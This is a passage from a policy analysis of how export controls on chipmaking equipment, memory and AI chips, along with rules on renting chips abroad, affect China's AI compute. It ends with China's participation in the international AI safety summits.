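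By this method, American controls raised other countries' equipment exports to China by 66 percent, or roughly $11 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the EU, 94 percent for Singapore and 65 percent for Japan, while Taiwan's exports fell by 38 percent. American equipment exports did not change significantly. The Select Committee's figures fit this pattern, since the non-American firms earned much more from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its rules for American toolmakers.

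The 66 percent estimate may overstate the effect. Beijing was subsidising new fabs at the time, so demand for the controlled machines in particular may have grown even without the controls. When the economists let Chinese demand change separately for each broader group of products, the estimate falls to about 37 percent.

Chinese fabs were also buying early because they expected more controls. The American rules of October 2022 raised other countries' exports by 28 percent, and the rules of late 2023 raised them by 74 percent. By then the Netherlands and Japan had introduced their own controls, which gave fabs good reason to order whatever they could still get. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that the heads of ASML and ASM International said in July 2024 that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" their purchases. The Dutch and Japanese controls may even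 have increased the two countries' sales in the short run.

ASML's sales to China have since slowed, but by less than their falling share of its revenue suggests. Caixin Global (2026) puts that share at 36 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 percent in 2026, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026). But ASML's total sales are growing. ASML (2026) reported €32.7 billion for 2025, and 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) gives a forecast of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026. Sales to China would therefore fall from about €10.8 billion in 2025 to €8.9 billion in 2026, or by less than a fifth. The real fall may be smaller still, because ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* describes the 33 percent as a share of machine sales, excluding servicing.

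China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales fell from about 43 percent to 34 percent in the quarter to March 2025, according to the company's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The company then had record worldwide sales of ¥2.44 trillion in the year to March 2026, as Investing.com's *Tokyo Electron FY2026 slides* reports. In October it forecast an 87 percent jump in operating profit, which Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026) links to the AI boom. With so much demand elsewhere, both companies could probably absorb the loss of Chinese customers more easily than in 2024.

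### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. For each source of supply, Epoch estimates how many chips the available memory could equip. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, as the table shows for each type of chip.

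| Huawei chip | Memory it uses | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | About 880,000 |

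Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in the same year, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of that, and would be 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

The number of chips is less certain than the size of the gap. Half of the total is based on a reported Huawei plan to make 750,000 units of the 950PR. Epoch infers the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung chips, and calls this estimate highly speculative. Estimates for 2025 also varied widely. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 Chinese AI chips, a quarter of Epoch's figure for Huawei alone. But a higher count would barely change the gap. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire assumed Huawei would make two million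 chips in 2026 and still put their combined computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies other than Huawei also make AI chips. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own Zhenwu chips, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. If Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic AI computing output, as Epoch assumes, the whole country makes about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or 5 percent of what Nvidia makes.

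### Memory is the tightest limit for now

HBM is currently the part of an AI chip in shortest supply. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have had as many as 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits) in 2025, enough for 750,000 chips with two dies each. But SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory, which makes it better at reading a user's prompt than at training.

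Low yield, the share of dies that work, makes Chinese processors expensive. If defects are spread evenly across a wafer, yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch gives the example of a phone chip with an area of 137 square millimetres and a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, the yield of any other die is

yield = 0.7^(area ÷ 137)

Eighteen percent of 665-square-millimetre dies, the size used in the Ascend 910C, would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's dies, which are about 400 square millimetres. The smaller design would give Huawei about three times as many working dies from the same amount of silicon, although each does less computing.

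SMIC seems able to make enough processors even at that yield. A wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller dies, and about 50 would work. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch's estimate need two dies each, so they would take about 3,600 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to raise its most advanced production fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Phone chips use some of that capacity, and Huawei loses more chips in packaging.

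SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend chip, while TSMC takes about three months for similar processes. If SMIC's yields are much worse than in this example, processors could run short too.

Epoch expects memory to become less of a limit by 2028. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch breaks the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese HBM into two parts:

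| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Lithography helps explain the second row. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. SMIC will struggle to close that gap without EUV machines, so the Dutch refusal to sell them will probably restrict Chinese AI chips more in 2028 than it does now.

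### What EUV sales or a DUV cutoff would change

Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of Huawei's output under looser and tighter equipment rules. All the cases below assume that American limits on chips and memory stay in place. The 2026 figures include foreign memory, but the 2028 figures assume that Huawei has used up its stockpile and smuggles nothing.

| Equipment rules | H100-equivalents in 2026 | H100-equivalents in 2028 |
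|---|---|---|
| EUV sales allowed since 2019 | About 1.8 million | About 2 million |
| Today's rules | 0.88 million | About 1 million |
| No DUV sales after 2026 | 0.88 million | 0.5 to 1 million |
| No DUV sales or servicing after 2026 | 0.88 million | 0.4 to 1 million |

The EUV row assumes that SMIC would have matched TSMC's transistor density and that this would have doubled each chip's computing power. That is generous to SMIC, because buying the machines would not have given it TSMC's experience. Memory would still have limited the number of chips, but the estimate ignores that memory makers can use EUV too. Even with twice its present output, Huawei would make only about 8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

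The effect of a DUV cutoff depends mostly on CXMT. If CXMT could not expand HBM production beyond the 30,000 wafers a month expected at the end of 2026, Huawei would make about half as many chips in 2028 as Epoch projects. If CXMT's machines also lost a fifth of their capacity each year without servicing (an invented rate), Huawei's 2028 output would fall to about 0.4 million chips.

But HBM takes up only about 9 percent of CXMT's memory wafers. CXMT could reach Epoch's projection without any new DUV machines by raising that share to about 18 percent, or to 23 percent if servicing stopped as well. It would have to make less memory for phones and computers, and it would still need equipment for stacking. SMIC could similarly give AI processors priority over phone chips. If Beijing chose to protect AI, a cutoff would therefore first reduce the supply of chips for ordinary electronics.

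Later, this kind of substitution will not be enough. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, and China uses about 600,000 wafers a month for HBM, nearly twice CXMT's entire present memory capacity. To reach that output, China would need many more lithography machines from ASML, Nikon or a Chinese company.

### Whose rules cause the shortage

American rules account for most of the shortage in 2026. The United States restricted exports of HBM in December 2024, and it controls sales of Nvidia's chips. The main Dutch contribution is the block on EUV exports, which by the estimate above cuts Huawei's potential output roughly in half. The United States shares the credit, since it pressed for the block and could probably maintain it alone.

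Japan's contribution is harder to isolate, because Tokyo Electron competes with American companies in etching and deposition. According to Epoch's list of the machines used to stack chips, export controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical connections between layers, but not Tokyo Electron's. HBM, China's scarcest input, needs those connections, so Japan could restrict China's supply by controlling exports of Tokyo Electron's machines too.

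Trade data cannot show precisely how much each country's controls have cut China's supply of AI chips. The customs codes that Bonnet and colleagues used do not distinguish older DUV machines from newer ones, or show whether a fab will use a machine for AI chips. The Japanese and Dutch rules took effect in July and September 2023, between two rounds of American controls, so later changes in trade may reflect all of them. The data also stop in August 2024, just before the Netherlands began requiring export licences for two older ASML models. Separating the effects would require records of which machines each government refused to license and which factories had ordered them.

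### What happened to Nvidia's sales

Allowing exports of finished chips can affect China's supply more than years of equipment controls. In December 2025 the US government said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire considered the effect of Nvidia exporting three million in 2026. An H200 has about the same peak computing speed as an H100, so these exports would have brought China more than three times Huawei's output for the year.

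Other forecasters expected Nvidia to hold less of China's AI chip market. Bernstein analysts predicted that its share would fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years. The market research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to take about half of the high-end market in 2026.

By spring 2026, Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to China, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had zero share of the Chinese market. The US government required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations.

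Part of the shortage was therefore China's own choice. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal to import Nvidia's weaker H20 chips "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". CSIS gives more weight to Beijing's goal of self-reliance. Either way, the full shortage can't be attributed to foreign controls.

Chinese developers still have the Nvidia chips they bought in earlier years, and some smuggle or rent more. Smuggled chips do not appear in official trade figures, so nobody can reliably say what share of China's total they make up. Analysts estimate from production that new domestic chips supply about 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year, but that figure excludes the Nvidia chips that developers already own, smuggle or rent.

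### From chips to models

Huawei's output is small, but it is still large compared with the number of chips a single training run needs. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at the rate used earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. Probably none of the Chinese models discussed earlier used that many operations.

Ascend chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, and half of the 2026 chips are 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. The other half could still support about ten such runs at once if their owners used them only for that.

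A well-funded Chinese company can therefore still train a large model during a chip shortage, but it has fewer chips for experiments before the main run and for serving customers afterwards. The constraint will tighten if training runs keep growing. McGuire estimates that frontier training compute has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If a run that needs 32,000 H100s today grew at that rate for two more years, it would need about 570,000, more than half of the output that Epoch projects for Huawei in 2028.

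Chinese models lag surprisingly little given how much less computing power Huawei makes than Nvidia. If training compute alone determined ability, the same growth rate would imply that a lag of four to eight months meant Chinese developers used 1.6 to 2.6 times less compute. Huawei makes about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, which would correspond to a lag of more than two years. Nvidia chips bought earlier explain some of the difference, and more efficient training methods and distillation from American models probably explain some too. A country with few chips can also concentrate them on a few models.

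Developers nevertheless describe the shortage as serious. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 technical paper for V3.2. A year later, MiniMax's founder made a similar complaint about M4. Both companies would benefit from looser controls, but their complaints fit the production figures.

The controls have changed which hardware Chinese developers use, but it is much harder to tell how much better their models would be if they could count on getting Nvidia chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch. DeepSeek then optimised V4, released in April 2026, to run on Ascends. Meituan and China Telecom have since trained large models entirely on Chinese chips. These companies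 changed their software and engineering because they could not count on Nvidia.

### Do the controls bind, or mainly speed up substitution?

McGuire and Epoch think the controls are holding China back, citing the small amount of computing power Huawei can produce. In a 2026 analysis, CSIS accepts that the controls restrict China in the short run but argues that their main effect has been to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment. Chinese toolmakers supplied about 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share then rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, and reached 40 percent in etching and deposition. Beijing had for years urged chipmakers to buy local equipment, with disappointing results, and CSIS thinks they started buying more of it because they feared losing access to foreign machines.

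CSIS's 2024 study is more sceptical that the controls caused China's shift to domestic equipment. Beijing set its localisation targets in 2015, before any of the major controls. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells and the machines that make them, without US export controls on that equipment. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after 2022, though growth was if anything slightly slower afterwards. However, the study predates the jump to 35 percent, so it cannot rule out a later effect.

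The two sides disagree partly because one is measuring China's share of the equipment market and the other its supply of AI chips. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production. Those sales raise China's share of the equipment market but add nothing to its supply of AI chips, which need a much finer process. The controls can restrict that supply for several years while helping Chinese companies replace simpler foreign machines.

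China has made the least progress in lithography. Beijing's 2015 plan called for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The Select Committee found that no Chinese company had yet produced a commercially viable DUV machine. CSIS mentions reports that former ASML engineers built an EUV prototype in Shenzhen with parts from older ASML machines. Epoch doubts that Chinese advanced lithography will be ready before 2030, since a prototype is far from a machine that can print wafers reliably all day.

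ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had not made significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He has an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but his remark is consistent with his finance chief's warning about the MATCH Act, since a ban on DUV sales could motivate those companies.

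Huawei is also trying to reduce its need for advanced lithography. It plans to stack two layers of processor circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and expects its first Ascend chip with this design in 2030. The machines that bond the layers come largely from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands, and Epoch lists them as free of export controls. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Dutch and Austrian officials could still restrict these machines before Chinese fabs have all they need, but the Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026.

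## What do Korean memory, Taiwanese foundries and Asian data centres add?

Equipment controls limit what Chinese factories can make, but Chinese AI developers also depend on hardware made or located in other countries. Many of the AI chips that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 combined processors from Taiwan with memory from South Korea. Chinese developers also rent American chips in data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and other countries. A data centre can lock out a customer in a day, while a halt in hardware supplies could take years to affect developers if they had stockpiled the hardware.

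### Korean memory

Huawei got most of its HBM from Samsung and a smaller amount from SK Hynix, the other large Korean maker, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Samsung had trouble selling its HBM to Western AI chipmakers, so Chinese customers were an important outlet. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks directly to China. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

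Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in a single month. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, announced that it would restrict HBM sales to China. Sellers had until 31 December to comply, and buyers had known for months that a ban was likely.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this stockpile Huawei still had at the start of 2026, assuming that an Ascend 910B needs four stacks, a 910C needs eight, and a fifth of the chips fail during packaging.

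| | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled in China by the end of 2024 | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's assumed share (80%) | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

The remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch thinks Huawei also smuggled memory during 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. Chips with foreign HBM, including those that use memory smuggled in 2026, account for about 43 percent of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will have had about two years to prepare for the full effect of the ban.

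In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast a much sharper drop, with Huawei making only about 300,000 chips in 2026 even though its supply of processors could have supported more than 5 million. Epoch's estimate is higher mainly because it includes the 950PR, which does not need HBM.

The US imposed the ban through BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), which extended US controls to more goods made abroad. Seoul seems to have followed that rule rather than writing a similar one. The rule did not stop Samsung from shipping 7 million memory stacks in December 2024. On Epoch's assumptions about Huawei's share and packaging losses, those stacks were enough for 560,000 Ascend 910Cs, almost as many as Huawei made in 2025. An immediate Korean ban could therefore have deprived Huawei of most of a year's output of its best chip.

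It would have cost Samsung perhaps $1.7 billion in sales, if the stacks held 16 gigabytes each and sold for $15 a gigabyte. Epoch assumes that price for smuggled memory, and Samsung's legal price was probably lower.

South Korea can do much less now. Epoch estimates that chips using memory smuggled this year provide less than 5 percent of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. Patel and colleagues allege that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday sent HBM to China attached to chips that did not work. Patel's team thought this trade had stopped by September 2025, but Epoch infers from the two companies' later sales that some smuggling continued. Better Korean checks on Samsung's distributors could reduce the smuggling and would cost Samsung little while memory is scarce worldwide.

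Korean prosecutors have also pursued people accused of leaking memory technology to Chinese companies. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT caught up partly by hiring engineers from Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron. Prosecutions may deter engineers from taking documents with them, but CXMT would keep what it has already learned. Any effect on CXMT's output would be hard to detect. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make enough HBM for at most 300,000 AI chips in 2026, while AI Frontiers expected all Chinese makers combined to make enough for about 600,000.

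### Taiwanese foundries

Huawei used another company's orders to obtain more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, by SemiAnalysis's count, in violation of American export controls. Epoch reports that in 2024 Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch describes as a shell company. A foundry can see the customer's name and the design it is asked to make, but it may not know who will end up with the chips.

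Analysts could trace the dies by taking finished chips apart. A teardown cited by Epoch found TSMC processors and Korean memory inside the Ascend 910C.

These dies covered much of Huawei's production for two years. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so the Ascend chips that SemiAnalysis counted for 2024 and 2025 needed about 2 million dies. TSMC's dies could have been enough for all of them, even with some losses in packaging, although SMIC made some too. SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026, when it thought SMIC would be able to make enough processors itself. The Taiwanese dies gave SMIC time to improve, so stopping similar orders now would hurt Huawei less than it would have in 2024.

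Taiwan has put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list, so Taiwanese companies need a government licence to send them controlled goods. This gives Taipei a legal basis to act without Washington. But a listed company can easily get around the controls by ordering through a company like Sophgo.

The United States responded with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which made foundries check more carefully whose chips they were making. BIS now presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore restricted, unless the designer is approved or the foundry can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS made that presumption harder to overcome, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*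 (2026). TSMC must follow the rule regardless of what the Taiwanese government decides.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get network switches and server processors from TSMC. A large cluster of Ascend chips needs these parts, although they don't train models themselves. Making them at SMIC would use capacity that could go to AI processors.

Taiwan could put more pressure on SMIC by restricting orders that are legal today. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo have their processors made at TSMC. If they had to move to SMIC, they would compete with Huawei for SMIC's most advanced production lines. The resulting shortage of capacity would probably begin within months, once the phone makers had used up their stocks, but Beijing could tell SMIC to prioritise AI chips. TSMC would lose legitimate customers, and most of the immediate harm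 would fall on companies that do not make AI chips.

### Why renting chips abroad was legal

American export controls mainly cover goods that cross a border. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, explains how this left Chinese developers able to rent computing power abroad. A data centre in South-east Asia could legally buy Nvidia chips, and a Chinese developer could then send it training jobs over the internet without any chips going to China.

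Renting was illegal if a company on an American sanctions list did it without permission, or if the renter hid its identity behind a shell company or lied to the operator. Shipping the chips on to China was also illegal. The law was less settled than developers may have hoped. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, in its November 2026 rule, as "contestable".

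Several people in the industry told Caijing that Chinese companies often train models abroad and run them at home. This makes sense because training needs thousands of fast, closely connected chips for a few months, while inference can use weaker chips but continues for as long as people use the model. A country that hosts the data centres used for training can therefore affect frontier development directly, which a government cannot do by blocking an app.

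### Who rents, and how much

A New York Times analysis found that at least 29 of the 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have Chinese part-owners or customers (described in Faisal, 2026, *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia*). ByteDance and Alibaba are among the customers. The newspaper also found that the company Speedmatrix had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore (reported in Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

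In the best-known case, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". These chips belong to the Blackwell generation and are newer and much faster than the H100. Kratsios called this a breach of export rules, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Kratsios did not say how many chips Moonshot had used, so it is impossible to tell from his statement how much they contributed to Kimi K3.

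Moonshot may also have used banned chips inside China. Bloomberg reported in November that the company had agreed to rent 32 servers there with Nvidia B300 chips (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). Moonshot disputes the documents behind the report. At the usual eight chips per server, this would be 256 chips, enough for useful experiments but too few to train a model of K3's size in a reasonable time.

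Few outsiders know how much computing Chinese developers rent in total. Caijing cites an estimate that contracted data centre capacity in Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts. If Chinese AI developers used 100 megawatts of this, a figure chosen only for illustration, they could run about 70,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. That is more than twice as many chips as a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations needs.

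Sales records are a poor guide to how many chips are rented or smuggled. Singapore accounts for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address, but Caijing reports that more than 99 percent of the hardware billed there goes elsewhere, mostly to data centres in the region. Some of it may have reached China illegally. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

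### What the new American rules change

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began reviewing overseas chip rentals in August 2026, after Kimi K3's release drew attention to them. By early November, Chinese companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they expected new limits, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (AsiaOne, 2026).

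The limits came a few days later. BIS (2026) described the aim as stopping companies from using remote computing to get around controls on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November and has two main parts:

- **Data centres anywhere.** Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, or to those with a Chinese parent.
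- **Chips for five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The first part of the rule also covers Japan and Europe, so moving the work to a richer country would not avoid it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot asked about Nvidia chips in Europe, mainly for inference but also for training.

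The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the rate used earlier, 760 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. That is roughly 70 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 42 times as many chips to finish in that time. A Chinese developer can still rent enough chips for experiments or a modest model without triggering the rule. Splitting a run between several sites would not help it train a much larger one, because BIS counts linked data centres as one.

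Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should work well on operators that want to keep buying Nvidia chips, but it may be weaker against those that already have all they need.

The Remote Access Security Act would deal with this more directly by treating remote access to a chip as an export. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and by August it was pending in the Senate, according to Caijing. If it became law, BIS would have clear authority over the rental of chips as well as their shipment to the data centre.

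### What a host government could do, and at what cost

A host government could stop a rental within days, whereas a ban on chipmaking machines leaves every machine already in China running. If Malaysia ordered its data centres to stop serving Moonshot, the operators could close the company's accounts and rent the chips to someone else. Moonshot could copy its partly trained model and continue training elsewhere, but it would have to find thousands of available chips during a worldwide shortage.

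Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reports that Moonshot's next model, K4, will be much larger than K3 and that the company wants more Blackwell chips for it. If Moonshot plans to train K4 on rented chips, losing access to them would delay the model or force the company to make it smaller. New equipment controls, by contrast, would probably come too late to affect K4.

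So far, host governments have mostly helped enforce American decisions. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Speedmatrix. The same day, Malaysia was preparing a notice telling data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). The Malaysian government has also said that data centres must follow the American chip rules (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*).

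Singapore has been more guarded. It said it was studying the rule (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). It added that it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (statement quoted in Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). That leaves open what Singapore would do about a Chinese developer that rents chips legally.

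Malaysia has a lot to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion. If a third of that depended on Chinese owners or customers, roughly the share of large data centres that did in the New York Times analysis, about RM42 billion would be at risk, or 12 percent of all approved investment. Many of those data centres could find other customers, though. A former manager of one Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen".

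Refusing to cooperate could hurt Malaysia more than cooperating, because nearly all of the industry's plans for AI depend on American chips. Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that under the new rule Washington may impose import restrictions or further licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. As the threatened party in the p × L > C calculation, Malaysia faces a loss (L) large enough that it should usually comply even if it doubts that Washington will act.

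Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, points out that South-east Asia has appealed to investors partly because it is willing to do business with both the United States and China. A host that cut off Chinese developers on its own would lose some of that appeal, and the developers could try a neighbouring country. The worldwide American rule makes it harder for developers to move, but it also leaves less for a host to decide. Even if Malaysia withdrew its notice, its data centres would still need American licences for new chips.

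## What did inviting China to the AI summits achieve?

Export controls and chip rental rules restrict Chinese developers. In 2023 the UK instead offered China a seat at the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Further summits followed in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). None of the hosts threatened Chinese developers with a penalty, so in the p × L > C calculation a company that broke a promise had only its reputation to lose. The invitation could work only by persuading people or putting them in touch with each other.

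### The invitation to Bletchley Park

The UK was keen to invite China to its AI summit, but Japan thought the G7 should agree on its own approach first, according to a Nikkei report cited by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed the invitation in September. He argued that Britain could not protect its public from AI while excluding one of the leading AI countries, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*.

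Former British prime minister Liz Truss asked Rishi Sunak to reconsider the invitation. She wrote that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, The Independent reported. Sunak answered a week before the summit that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). Garfinkel and Heim had suggested in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that the chance to bring China into global AI governance might be brief.

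The UK also had a more self-interested reason for inviting China. Several G7 leaders were staying away, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) argued that China's presence would help Britain claim a leading role in AI governance. China accepted but left room to withdraw. The United States had just tightened its chip controls, and the day after that Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures".

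Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also includes Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. Of the six developers that matter most here, only Alibaba was on the list. DeepSeek and Moonshot were just months old at the time.

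Wu shared the opening stage with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" governments, and the UK did not list China as a participant. Before the meeting, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* reports that the Chinese ministry later said Wu had attended, although he did not appear in the group photograph.

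The two days produced very different agreements. China signed the first, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), along with 27 other countries and the EU. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to study the risks together, develop their own national policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024. The declaration encourages developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities, but it has no deadlines, inspections or penalties and lets each country take its own approach. Truss worried that China would break its word, but a government could sign this text without changing what it was doing.

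Ten countries, the EU and ten companies backed a second, more demanding agreement on government testing of new models for dangerous abilities before and after release (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). Sunak welcomed that the companies had agreed to deepen the UK's "privileged access" to their models (Sunak, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). China did not back the testing agreement, and its ministry would not tell Reuters why. No Chinese company took part either.

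### What China signed at later summits

| Date | Text | Did the Chinese government sign? | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Study risks together and set their own policies |
| November 2023 | Bletchley testing statement | No | Test new models before and after release |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | No | Cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusion |
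| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Yes | Promote inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Yes | Cooperate voluntarily on secure and trustworthy AI |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | No | Build a common system for evaluating models and reporting incidents |

China has signed the summits' broad texts but not those on testing or risk thresholds. The 2025 Paris statement was so general that China signed it while the United States refused, as did the UK, which had fought to invite China.

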